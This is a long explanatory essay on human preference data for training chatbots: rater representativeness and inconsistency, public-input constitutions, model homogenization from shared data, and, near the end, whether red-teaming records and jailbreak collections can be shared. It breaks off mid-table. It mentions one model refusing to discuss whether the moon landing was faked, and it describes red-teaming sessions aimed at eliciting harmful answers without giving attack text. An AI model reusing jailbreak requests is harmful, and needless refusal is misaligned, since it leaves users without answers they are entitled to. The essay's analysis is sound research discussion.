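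OpenAI tested whether the model had merely learned the tastes of these 40 people. Raters who had produced none of the training data liked InstructGPT about as much as the original group did. In another test, reward models trained on data from four-fifths of the raters predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had learned from. These results are fairly reassuring about individual quirks but less so about shared ones, because the new raters came from the same vendors.

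For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to find people who would disagree. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples of Britain and the United States roughly matched to the census. Participants earned £9 an hour for a task that averaged 70 minutes. They described their values and what they wanted from a chatbot, then chatted with models about subjects they chose, including ones they considered controversial. They scored answers from up to four models at a time, drawn from a total of 21.

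Participants mostly agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful. They disagreed much more about how important it was for the chatbot to share their values, with an average rating of 54 out of 100 and a wide spread. Background also influenced what people asked. Participants from the United States raised abortion more often than those from any other region, so a developer that collects prompts from American users will gather more judgements about abortion than one that collects them elsewhere.

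The choice of participants changed which models ranked highest. One Google model ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, and a model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among people from Africa than it did overall. The models date from 2023, so these rankings are out of date, but the disagreements between people probably persist.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different groups of Americans choose one model for everybody. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that others rated poorly. When the group contained only men, other people tended to get a model they liked less. Compared with representative groups, groups of 100 white participants picked models that did slightly better on average for the whole population but worse for people who weren't white.

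No choice of raters could have produced a model that suited everybody. In the American sample, even the most popular model was a person's top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. PRISM also reached only English speakers who had signed up for online work, and they were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

Reward models trained on more general data do poorly on PRISM. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model from the OpenAssistant project on participants from seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. It predicted their choices 58.55% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and only 51.64% of the time for Mexico. Further training on each country's own ratings raised the average to about 62%. The modest gain suggests that nationality explains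 only a small part of why people choose differently, though some countries also had little training data.

Outsiders know little about the people who rate the leading chatbots. Coyne found that technical reports often justify how developers choose and check raters only partly or implicitly, or not at all. Even California's disclosure law has not led OpenAI to name its vendors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) adds that the datasets researchers can analyse do not reliably identify individual raters and usually lack records of workload, breaks and earlier exposure to disturbing material. NVIDIA's release describes its raters in more detail than most, but unlike PRISM, it doesn't link the ratings to the raters' views.

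### How the mix of raters changes the result

An example shows why an outsider might want to know who rated the answers. Suppose two groups compare two answers about beef. Answer A is balanced, and answer B tells the reader to stop eating beef. Group 1 prefers A 90% of the time. Group 2, which cares more about animal welfare, prefers A only 20% of the time. The developer pools the ratings and fits a reward model to them using the Bradley–Terry formula.

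| Who rates | Share preferring A | Reward gap, rA − rB |
|---|---|---|
| 80% group 1, 20% group 2 | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% | ln(0.76 / 0.24) = +1.15 |
| 30% group 1, 70% group 2 | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% | ln(0.41 / 0.59) = −0.36 |
| Group 1 alone | 90% | +2.20 |
| Group 2 alone | 20% | −1.39 |

Training pushes the chatbot towards the balanced answer with the first mix and towards telling people to give up beef with the second. The result reverses once group 1 supplies less than about 43% of the ratings. A vendor could cause this reversal just by recruiting in a different city, without anyone changing their mind, rating carelessly or tampering with the file. An auditor who checked only the quality of individual ratings would find nothing wrong.

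Neither pooled score works well for both groups. If the chatbot always gives A, it gives group 1 its preferred answer 90% of the time and group 2 only 20%. If it always gives B, the figures are 10% and 80%. Matching the raters to the population lets the majority's preference decide, which may be the fairest way to choose a single answer, but it doesn't help people who prefer the other answer.

Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when people who lose one vote can win others. Group 2 would have a stronger complaint if it also lost on zoos, leather and animal testing. A developer could give that group's votes more weight on questions that particularly affect it, as Ouyang and colleagues suggest for text about minorities. This idea is harder to apply to beef, because cattle farmers, vegetarians and people worried about the climate could all say the question particularly affects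 them.

Developers could also train models that adapt to different groups. They would then need records of each rater's group, which could expose raters' politics or religion if they leaked. Ouyang and colleagues warn that a model built for one group can still affect everybody else. For example, a school that chose one group's chatbot would be choosing it for every pupil.

### Whether the ratings express settled views

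Real raters sometimes disagree with themselves, unlike the groups in the example, whose preferences stay fixed. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for people who had judged the same or very similar material more than once. PluriHarms participants scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues called a pair of scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. About 20% of the similar pairs in PRISM were inconsistent, as were 36% in PluriHarms. One PRISM participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms participant gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version.

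The researchers then examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They judged 25 of these to be "non-attitudes", answers from people who had no real preference but had to say something. In another 14, people seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. One participant scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Only one looked like a genuine view that had not yet settled. Since the researchers picked all 44 for their inconsistency, these proportions don't apply to PRISM as a whole.

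The inconsistency in PluriHarms did not cancel out over many ratings. The less consistent half of the participants gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent participants reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. A developer could not have avoided the problem by screening participants for traits such as age or ideology, because these explained little or none of the inconsistency.

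The filtered verdicts are not necessarily the true ones. Someone who scores almost every prompt near 100 will look very consistent without having thought hard about any of them, and such raters might explain part of the 13-point difference. In PRISM, participants moved a slider without seeing the number, so some variation is only imprecision. They also scored answers side by side, and the same plain "Hi there!" may seem worse next to a livelier greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

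Working conditions could also push many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people under prolonged stress might come to reward different answers. If a vendor's whole workforce were under similar strain, collecting more ratings would not average out the effect. This hypothesis has no data behind it yet, but a developer could test it by giving raters the same comparisons at the start and end of a difficult project.

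These results most clearly weaken ratings as evidence. Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting are very weak evidence of its quality. It is harder to judge whether the results also weaken the ratings' authority, because voters can be inconsistent too, and no democracy takes away their votes for it. If a developer has promised to follow a representative group, it can't fairly exclude members whose answers vary.

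Voters know an election is taking place, can hear the arguments and can vote differently next time. A rater scoring an answer between two other tasks usually has none of these advantages. Most ratings collected this way seem too weak a basis for authority, even if the raters are perfectly representative. A panel would have a better claim if its members could discuss a question, answer it in more than one wording and say that they had no view. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that survey answers can change dramatically when people can answer "don't know".

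The 18.6% figure also matters for control of the data. A developer that holds the records privately could try several ways of filtering raters, keep the one that produced the verdicts it wanted, and describe it as ordinary quality control. Publishing the filtering rule before collecting the ratings would prevent this, as would giving the unfiltered records to someone else.

### Public input without public ownership

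Developers have twice asked roughly a thousand people to help write the principles behind a model, while keeping control of the process. One of these projects used Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, called a constitution, so that people don't have to compare every pair of answers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) supports this approach, arguing that the public can read and debate a constitution far more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

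For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, collaborated on the project. The sample reflected the population by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company could not balance it by race. The researchers also left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had given unusable answers in a pilot. Participants voted on at least 30 statements and could then add their own. They cast 38,252 votes.

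The researchers did not simply take the statements with the most votes. Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers then calculated a score for each statement:

group-aware consensus = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

They kept statements that scored at least 0.723. Since neither probability can exceed 1, every statement they kept had an estimated support of at least about 72% in each group. This partly answers the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that the process is a kind of majority rule, because a large group could not impose its principles on a smaller one that strongly opposed them. But the protection covers only the two groups the software found, so a minority scattered across both, such as cattle farmers, could still lose every vote.

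A high threshold also leaves the hardest questions open. In the beef example, answer A would score 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and answer B 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so neither would come close to being included, whatever the size of the groups. The chatbot would still have to answer, and its answer would depend on more general principles and the rest of its training.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's put more weight on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, where Anthropic's described bad behaviour to avoid. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions they tested, and the two did equally well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing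 was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer.

On political questions, the public's model gave answers slightly less like those of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it declined to offer an opinion more often, as its impartiality principles encouraged. People who want a chatbot to be neutral may not want it to repeat their own opinions. Evidence of what people think about abortion therefore cannot replace asking them how a chatbot should talk about it.

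The researchers made most of the other decisions. They removed duplicate, offensive and irrelevant statements, including a demand that the AI report illegal activity, which a constitution could not make it do. They merged similar statements and reworded the rest as instructions. They set the threshold so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They left the model to decide what to do when two principles conflicted, without asking participants. Both models also learned helpfulness from the same human feedback, which the participants did not help choose.

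Huang and colleagues explained these choices and published the anonymised votes, so a critic could test a different threshold. But the participants had shaped an experimental model rather than a product. Anthropic itself later chose one principle from the exercise, on being accessible to people with disabilities, to use for its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI gave the public a more advisory role. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, rather than reviewing the Model Spec itself. Participants also explained their rankings and wrote criteria for a good answer.

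To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the document. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. OpenAI had already trained the model on human preferences, which may partly explain the match, so the figure doesn't quite mean that people agreed with 80% of the Model Spec. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

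OpenAI's researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its guidance on political content but did not adopt participants' preferences for allowing political content tailored to particular audiences or for allowing erotica. OpenAI acknowledged that it never asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and that a process with so many automated steps might not provide enough legitimacy.

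In Coyne's terms, OpenAI used its participants as evidence about public opinion. The company was fairly open about this and published the data, so a claim of responsibility laundering would be hard to support. But saying that the public had approved the Model Spec would be misleading. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still presents collective alignment as a way for the public to give feedback on a document that OpenAI maintains.

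OpenAI had reasonable grounds for rejecting some of the feedback. Participants judged each prompt separately, without considering whether a permissive rule might allow large-scale political manipulation or put children at risk. But OpenAI could have presented those objections to the same people and asked them to vote again. If it had also agreed beforehand to follow the vote or publish its reasons for refusing, the participants would have had some authority, even if OpenAI still held the data.

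## Whether shared datasets would improve alignment or make models alike

If developers pooled their feedback, each could learn from far more people than it could afford to ask on its own. But their chatbots might then all give the same answers and make the same mistakes. A cattle farmer who disliked what one chatbot said about beef would gain nothing by switching to another.

### Repetition, agreement and shared error

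Researchers use the word "homogenization" for several problems. A single model may produce repetitive output, such as a knock-knock joke in response to every request for a joke. Models from different companies may produce similar output, so someone who consults three chatbots gets much the same answer from each. Models may also share an error, so a patient who checks a dangerous dose with a second chatbot gets the same wrong number.

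A model can repeat itself without resembling other models. For example, five chatbots could each tell the same joke every time, but each a different joke. Models can also agree without sharing an error, as when all five give the same drug dose because it is correct.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether sameness is bad depends on the request. A question with one right answer, such as which Spanish-speaking country is largest, should get the same answer every time. A mathematics problem should get the same result, though the method can vary. A request for a riddle should produce different riddles. So if nurses' pooled ratings made every chatbot give the same correct dose, that would be a success. Sameness is a greater risk on questions where people reasonably disagree, such as whether to stop eating beef.

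### Why a better shared tool can give worse results

The worry that shared datasets would make models alike draws on theory from research on hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They proved that it can do harm even without the kind of unexpected shock people usually fear from monoculture, such as a disease that destroys a whole field of identical crops.

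In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. With an independent ranking of equal accuracy, it would often get that ranking's first choice, which is better on average under the model's assumptions. A firm may still prefer the algorithm because the algorithm makes a better choice when the firm hires first, but the firm ignores that this takes a better candidate from its rival. At some levels of accuracy, both firms adopt the algorithm and together hire worse people than if both had kept their own evaluators.

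The loss may not be large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proved a limit on how much welfare a similar hiring market can lose, and concluded that monoculture in that market does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Results about hiring also don't transfer directly to chatbots, because two chatbots can give the same good answer, while two firms cannot hire the same person. But an independent second opinion is valuable in both settings, and people lose that value when both opinions come from the same source.

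Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, came closer to the question of shared data. They extended "monoculture" to systems that share components, such as training data, and measured how often every system fails the same person:

H = (share of people whom every model fails) / (product of the models' failure rates)

If two models each fail 10% of people independently, they will both fail about 1% of people, and H is 1. If that overlap is 3% instead, H is 3.

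Bommasani and colleagues trained simple models on German loan records and US census data. Some models were trained on the same records, and others on separate random samples from the same source. Error rates were almost identical in both cases, but models that shared data generally made errors about the same people more often. This pattern did not hold in every test, and the difference shrank as the datasets grew, because large random samples from one source contain nearly the same information.

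In another experiment, contrary to the researchers' prediction, image models trained only on a collection of celebrity photographs shared more failures than models built on CLIP, a large model that had already learned from a much wider range of images. The researchers suspect that this wider training kept the CLIP-based models from learning the collection's quirks. If so, one broad shared dataset could be safer than several narrow ones.

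### What happens when five developers pool 500 raters

An invented example shows what developers gain and lose by pooling feedback data. Suppose 52% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and five developers each poll 100 randomly chosen raters, then train their chatbots to give the answer that wins their poll. The standard error of each poll is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so A's true share is only 0.4 standard errors above 50%. By the normal approximation, each developer has about a 34% chance of picking the less popular answer.

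If the five developers pool their 500 raters, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points and the chance of picking the less popular answer to about 18.5%, but all five then get the same result.

| | Separate polls of 100 | One pool of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| A given developer picks the less popular answer, B | 34% | 18.5% |
| All five pick B | 0.5% | 18.5% |
| At least one chatbot gives A | 99.5% | 81.5% |
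| At least one chatbot gives B | 88% | 18.5% |

Pooling makes each chatbot more likely to match the majority, but it makes users much less likely to find a different answer elsewhere. The 48% who prefer B might care more about the last row than the first. But separate polls give them that choice only by accident. A developer that knew 48% of people preferred B could offer it deliberately, and pooled data would give a better estimate of that figure.

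The example exaggerates the problem for most questions, because few are this close. If 70% of people preferred A, a poll of 100 would almost never give the wrong answer, and pooling would change little. Pooling would help more with learning the views of small groups. If one person in 20 is a vegan, a developer with 100 raters has about five vegans, which is too few to learn much from, while the pool has about 25.

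Pooling data does not remove a bias that all the raters share. Suppose most people prefer A, but a vendor tends to recruit people who like B, so only 48% of its raters prefer A. A developer with 100 of these raters would pick B about 66% of the time. Developers who pooled 500 of them would pick B about 81% of the time, and the extra data would make them more confident in the mistake.

If the developers used vendors with different biases, some of those biases would cancel out in the pooled data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use Mercor, so they may already be getting feedback from some of the same people. When developers share a vendor in this way, keeping their data private gives less protection than the table suggests.

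### How alike models already are

The best-known evidence that models give similar answers is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues. They asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor involving time, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. They also used software to score how similar two texts are, with 1 as the maximum. In one test, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8, whereas answers to different prompts typically scored about 0.1.

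Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy, because any two answers about time will resemble each other more than either resembles an answer about oxygen. They compared answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as describing time as a river and as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above the 0.8 similarity threshold. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than the first comparison implied.

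Schaeffer and colleagues also reread 2,150 of the original project's answers, from 43 models. A river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%, so the answers were still very concentrated, with one dominant idea and many rare alternatives. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and Jiang and colleagues had not measured how often people do so today. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers online, but left them out because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them. Ratings bought online probably carry the same risk.

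*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compared models with people on a simpler task. Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", and counted exact matches. The models named oak 95% of the time, but only 31% of people in an older study named it first. Across 20 categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. The comparison is rough because the people were American students around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. Still, the difference in procedure alone can't easily explain a gap this large.

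Shared errors are harder to measure. If two models each answer 80% of questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model has an independent 60% chance on the rest, their overall accuracy is still 80% but they will match on 76% of questions. A researcher who ignored difficulty would mistake the extra eight percentage points for evidence of monoculture.

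Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found this effect in real data in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. When they accounted for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement among 72 leading models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so questions that every model gets wrong because of a shared blind spot would just look hard. OpenAI's models seemed almost unrelated when Jo and colleagues compared them only with one another, but clearly related when they added other companies' models to the comparison.

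A larger collection of 451 mostly open models gave a clearer result. The models fell into two clusters that seemed to reflect who had made them rather than what they were good at, so Jo and colleagues concluded that some monoculture exists in that collection. They recommend choosing the baseline on theoretical grounds and checking whether the result holds under other reasonable baselines. Otherwise, supporters and opponents of shared data could each find a baseline that suited them.

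### Where the sameness comes from

Sharing preference data would matter less if models were already alike before they learned from it. A developer normally starts with a base model, which has only learned to continue text. The developer then trains it on examples of requests and good answers, which is called instruction tuning, and after that on preference data.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested four open models after each of these later stages. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how similar each model's answers to the same prompt were. After instruction tuning, the average similarity was already above 0.7 for most prompts. Preference training and a final stage of reinforcement learning raised it only slightly.

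The researchers then tried to change a model's habits by training a small base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about a thousand examples. Some of these showed how to write a metaphor but never mentioned time, yet the model still came to prefer comparing time to a river. Adding one example of a model's favourite comparison for a topic sharply raised that comparison's share, to between 48% and 92% depending on the topic. One example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model began to use that comparison only when the training data repeated it five to seven times.

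Even base models showed these habits if the prompt made them sound like an assistant. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help" before the request, the base version of Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers.

Parikh's census supports the same conclusion about agreement between models, which Fortier and colleagues did not measure. In one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after instruction tuning, then to 58% after preference training. Part of the first increase occurred because base models are bad at answering questions at all, but the base model already tended to rank the most common answer above the main alternatives.

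This can be reconciled with earlier research. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) reviews studies that mostly attribute the tendency to post-training, meaning all training after the base model. Instruction tuning is part of post-training, so both accounts could be right: the base model may already have the tendency, and post-training may make it dominant. Later training can also weaken it. In Parikh's census, two DeepSeek models that differed only in their later training scored very differently, with one giving more unusual answers.

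This evidence suggests that sharing comparisons would not make models' wording and ideas much more alike, and that keeping the comparisons private would not prevent the similarity. Sharing ideal answers, like the ones Katya wrote for Mercor, might be riskier. If five developers trained on one collection that favoured the usual metaphors, all five models would probably use them even more.

Metaphors are a narrow test, though, and Fortier and colleagues ran their training experiments on only one small model and five topics. Preference training may have a larger effect on the values a model expresses if raters have a real choice between values.

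### What raters can choose from

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by the Meta researchers behind Community Alignment, tested whether raters usually have that choice. It surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four answers to each. Three answers differed in their values, and the fourth was a model's default reply.

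The researchers placed people's choices on two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. In every country, people's preferences spread widely across both scales. When 21 leading models answered the same requests in English, almost all their scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side, and the models matched the preferences of only 41% of participants.

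That figure covers two scales and relies on GPT-4o's classification of the models' answers, which was 80% to 91% accurate in a test. The models leaned less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some leaned the other way in Hindi. Someone with traditional values may also be happy with a secular answer about train tickets. But the result still shows a serious problem with how developers collect feedback.

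Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, and others secular advice. If a model produces four secular answers, a religious rater can only choose the best of those. The Bradley–Terry formula will then estimate which secular answer is better, and adding raters will not reveal that many people wanted something else. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and a survival-oriented one 30%.

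The proposed remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The simplest version asks a model to write all four answers at once and make them "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets containing a traditional answer to 60% and the share containing a survival-oriented answer to 53%.

The researchers then tested whether models could learn more from these sets. They prepared three datasets using PRISM's prompts: one with ordinary samples from a single Llama model, one with PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and one with varied answers that the Llama model wrote as a set. GPT-4o picked the answer closest to a target value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained new models on its choices. Models trained on either of the first two datasets expressed the target value hardly better than the originals.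 Models trained on the varied answers beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.

GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the finished models, so the experiment measures what a model can learn from a set of answers, not whether people would like the result. A separate group of 3,603 human annotators, paid $28 to $90 an hour, made the 233,319 comparisons in the published dataset, mostly by choosing from varied answers. The dataset records each person's judgements separately, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts.

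Asking a model for variety doesn't always produce it. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named only 12 different fruits, and 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan. A model asked for "diverse values" may likewise return the same few views each time. People from groups that models tend to leave out could write some of the answers instead.

This weakens the case for merging the data developers already have. If all five developers in the earlier example had collected votes only on secular answers, the pool would contain 500 raters but no evidence about religious answers. A data trust or an open project would add more by choosing more useful answers to compare than by gathering more votes on the same kind.

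### Sharing judgements or sharing a reward model

"Sharing feedback" can mean several things, and they leave developers with different amounts of freedom.

| What developers share | What each can still decide | How their models could become alike |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and rater training | Whom to ask and how to use the ratings | They overlook the same subjects |
| Individual judgements, with a code for each rater | Whose judgements to count, how to combine them and what reward model to fit | They inherit the same gaps in raters and answers |
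| Majority verdicts | What reward model to fit | They never see the minority's view |
| One reward model | How to train the language model against it | They learn to exploit the same mistakes |

Sharing individual judgements leaves developers the most room to build different models. In the earlier example of two groups that disagree about beef, one developer could weight the groups to match the population. Another could give both groups equal weight, and a third could build a chatbot that adapts to each. None of them could make these choices with only a shared reward model.

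Some training methods need the full spread of opinion. Nelson Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small model on the percentage of Americans who chose each answer to survey questions. On a question about education spending, 54% called it a top priority, 34% called it important but not a top priority, and the rest ranked it lower. A dataset with only the most common answer to each question would have recorded only that education was a top priority. On questions the model had not seen, the average distance between its answers and people's fell from 0.22 to 0.13, where zero is a perfect match. But the same model lost some of its creative ability after similar training on answers from a game show.

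A shared reward model is cheap to use, outsiders can test it, and it reveals less about individual raters than their linked judgements do. But if it overrated long answers, for example, it would push every developer's chatbot towards them. According to Parikh, Jiang and colleagues also found that reward models favour the most common answers, so sharing one could make models repeat themselves more.

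Sharing ratings allows developers to build different models but does not guarantee that they will. Five developers could download the same dataset, run the same popular script and end up with nearly identical reward models. Whoever manages the dataset could make this less likely by publishing several reward models that combine the ratings in different ways. They could also keep some ratings from a separately recruited group out of training and use them to look for errors that all the models share.

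Nobody appears to have run the experiment that would best settle how much sameness shared feedback causes. It would start with five different base models and train them in four ways:

1. Each model learns from its own 100 raters.
2. Each model learns from its own 500 raters.
3. All five learn from the same 500 raters, but each developer fits its own reward model.
4. All five use one reward model fitted to those 500 raters.

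Comparing the first two arrangements would show the effect of having more data, comparing the second with the third would show the effect of sharing it, and comparing the last two would show how much of the models' similarity comes from the common reward model. Researchers would measure repetition, agreement and shared errors separately, collect human answers to the same prompts, and choose their baseline before seeing the results.

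The experiment by Bommasani and colleagues is the nearest precedent, but it used simple models that predicted things like loans and health insurance. If chatbots trained on the same human judgements but with separate reward models were nearly as varied as chatbots trained on separate data, the objection that open datasets make models alike would be much weaker.

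## Whether red-teaming records can be shared

A red-teaming record is the log of someone's attempt to make a model misbehave. Publishing one can do damage, whereas publishing the ranking of the two answers about beef would probably cause an argument at worst. If the attempt succeeded, the record contains both a request that got past the model's safeguards and the harmful answer. Deleting the answer isn't enough, because anyone who reads the request can send it again.

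A recorded request becomes less dangerous to share once the developer has trained the model to refuse it. But a developer that lets people download its models cannot fix the copies they already have, and the same request may work on another company's model. The training also makes the record less useful as a test, since a model that has learned to refuse particular requests may still answer harmful new ones. Testers also have to read whatever the model produces, so they see far more abuse and violence than people who compare ordinary answers.

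### Anthropic's release in 2022

Anthropic published 38,961 red-teaming records in August 2022. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 American crowdworkers produced them. Workers chatted with a model on a subject of their choice and tried to make it say something harmful. At each turn they saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their success from 0 to 4. Anthropic used many of these choices to train a reward model for harmlessness, so the same session could produce both preference data and a red-teaming record. Such a session would be hard to divide under a law that gave the two kinds of data to different owners.

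The workers counted about 35% of their attempts as successful. When reviewers scored a sample of 1,000 conversations, they agreed only modestly with the workers and with one another. Their agreement score was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The success rate a developer reports therefore depends partly on who scores the conversations, which is a reason to let outsiders see them.

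The collection also has large gaps. About 50 workers made 80% of the attempts. Ganguli and colleagues found no attempts to get malicious code from the models, although the models had trained partly on code. Anthropic's staff also knew of successful kinds of attack missing from the dataset. An outsider who tested a model only against this public collection could miss many weaknesses.

Anthropic took some care to protect the people doing the work. It warned them about what they might see, let them avoid upsetting subjects and encouraged them to take breaks. Reviewers, who read other people's conversations, could preview each one and skip it. Anthropic paid them by the hour rather than by quota, and they could talk to one another and to the researchers on Slack. In 49 survey responses from 15 reviewers, the average rating for feeling "upset" was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. That is encouraging,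 but the survey was optional, and reviewers who disliked the work may have left or not replied.

Ganguli and colleagues give reasons for and against publishing the records. Other researchers could use them to build filters for harmful text and to study how attacks work, and few could afford to collect their own. The crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. But someone could also use the records to train a deliberately harmful model or to find weaknesses in products already in use. The filter might have missed some personal information, and journalists might pick out the nastiest examples and give Anthropic bad press.

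A company deciding in private could easily present its commercial worry about bad press as a security concern. Ganguli and colleagues consulted academics and people at three other companies before publishing, but still felt they had made the decision "in a vacuum" and wanted a neutral forum for such questions. Publishing everything was easier to defend in 2022, when models could give an attacker much less help.

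### Who shares these records now

Developers themselves run the closest thing to that forum. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers and dangerous capabilities. The body's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged whole collections of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards.

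The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the terms on which its members share information. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part so far, though the Forum wants to add other developers and explore sharing with governments. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, which includes designing tests and generating training data to close known gaps. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements but gives no examples, so outsiders cannot judge how much it has helped.

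The Forum also says companies hold back because they fear that sharing a weakness will bring a regulatory penalty or a lawsuit, or help a competitor. It therefore argues that sharing information should not automatically trigger a duty to report it to the government. This makes sense for near misses, which companies might otherwise keep to themselves. But it could also mean that six companies know about a serious weakness before any regulator does, unless a separate law requires them to report it.

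Competition law is a further worry, because members are rivals exchanging confidential information. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed American bill that would help keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on security. Such a law would remove one reason for caution, but it would not give anyone outside the companies access to the records.

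Government testing does not guarantee that access either. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued over how little the government had revealed about its testing, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A government can have good reasons to hide the tests themselves, but it has weaker reasons to hide the rules for running them.

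Developers also choose outside testers directly. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI vets applicants to its red-teaming network, commissions each job and decides who gets it, and that some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes an alliance Microsoft has set up with universities, researchers and regional experts.

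### Four ways to share

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can check the developer's claims | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Whoever holds the records, and the decision is irreversible | Anyone, for the models tested | Everything, including weaknesses nobody has fixed |
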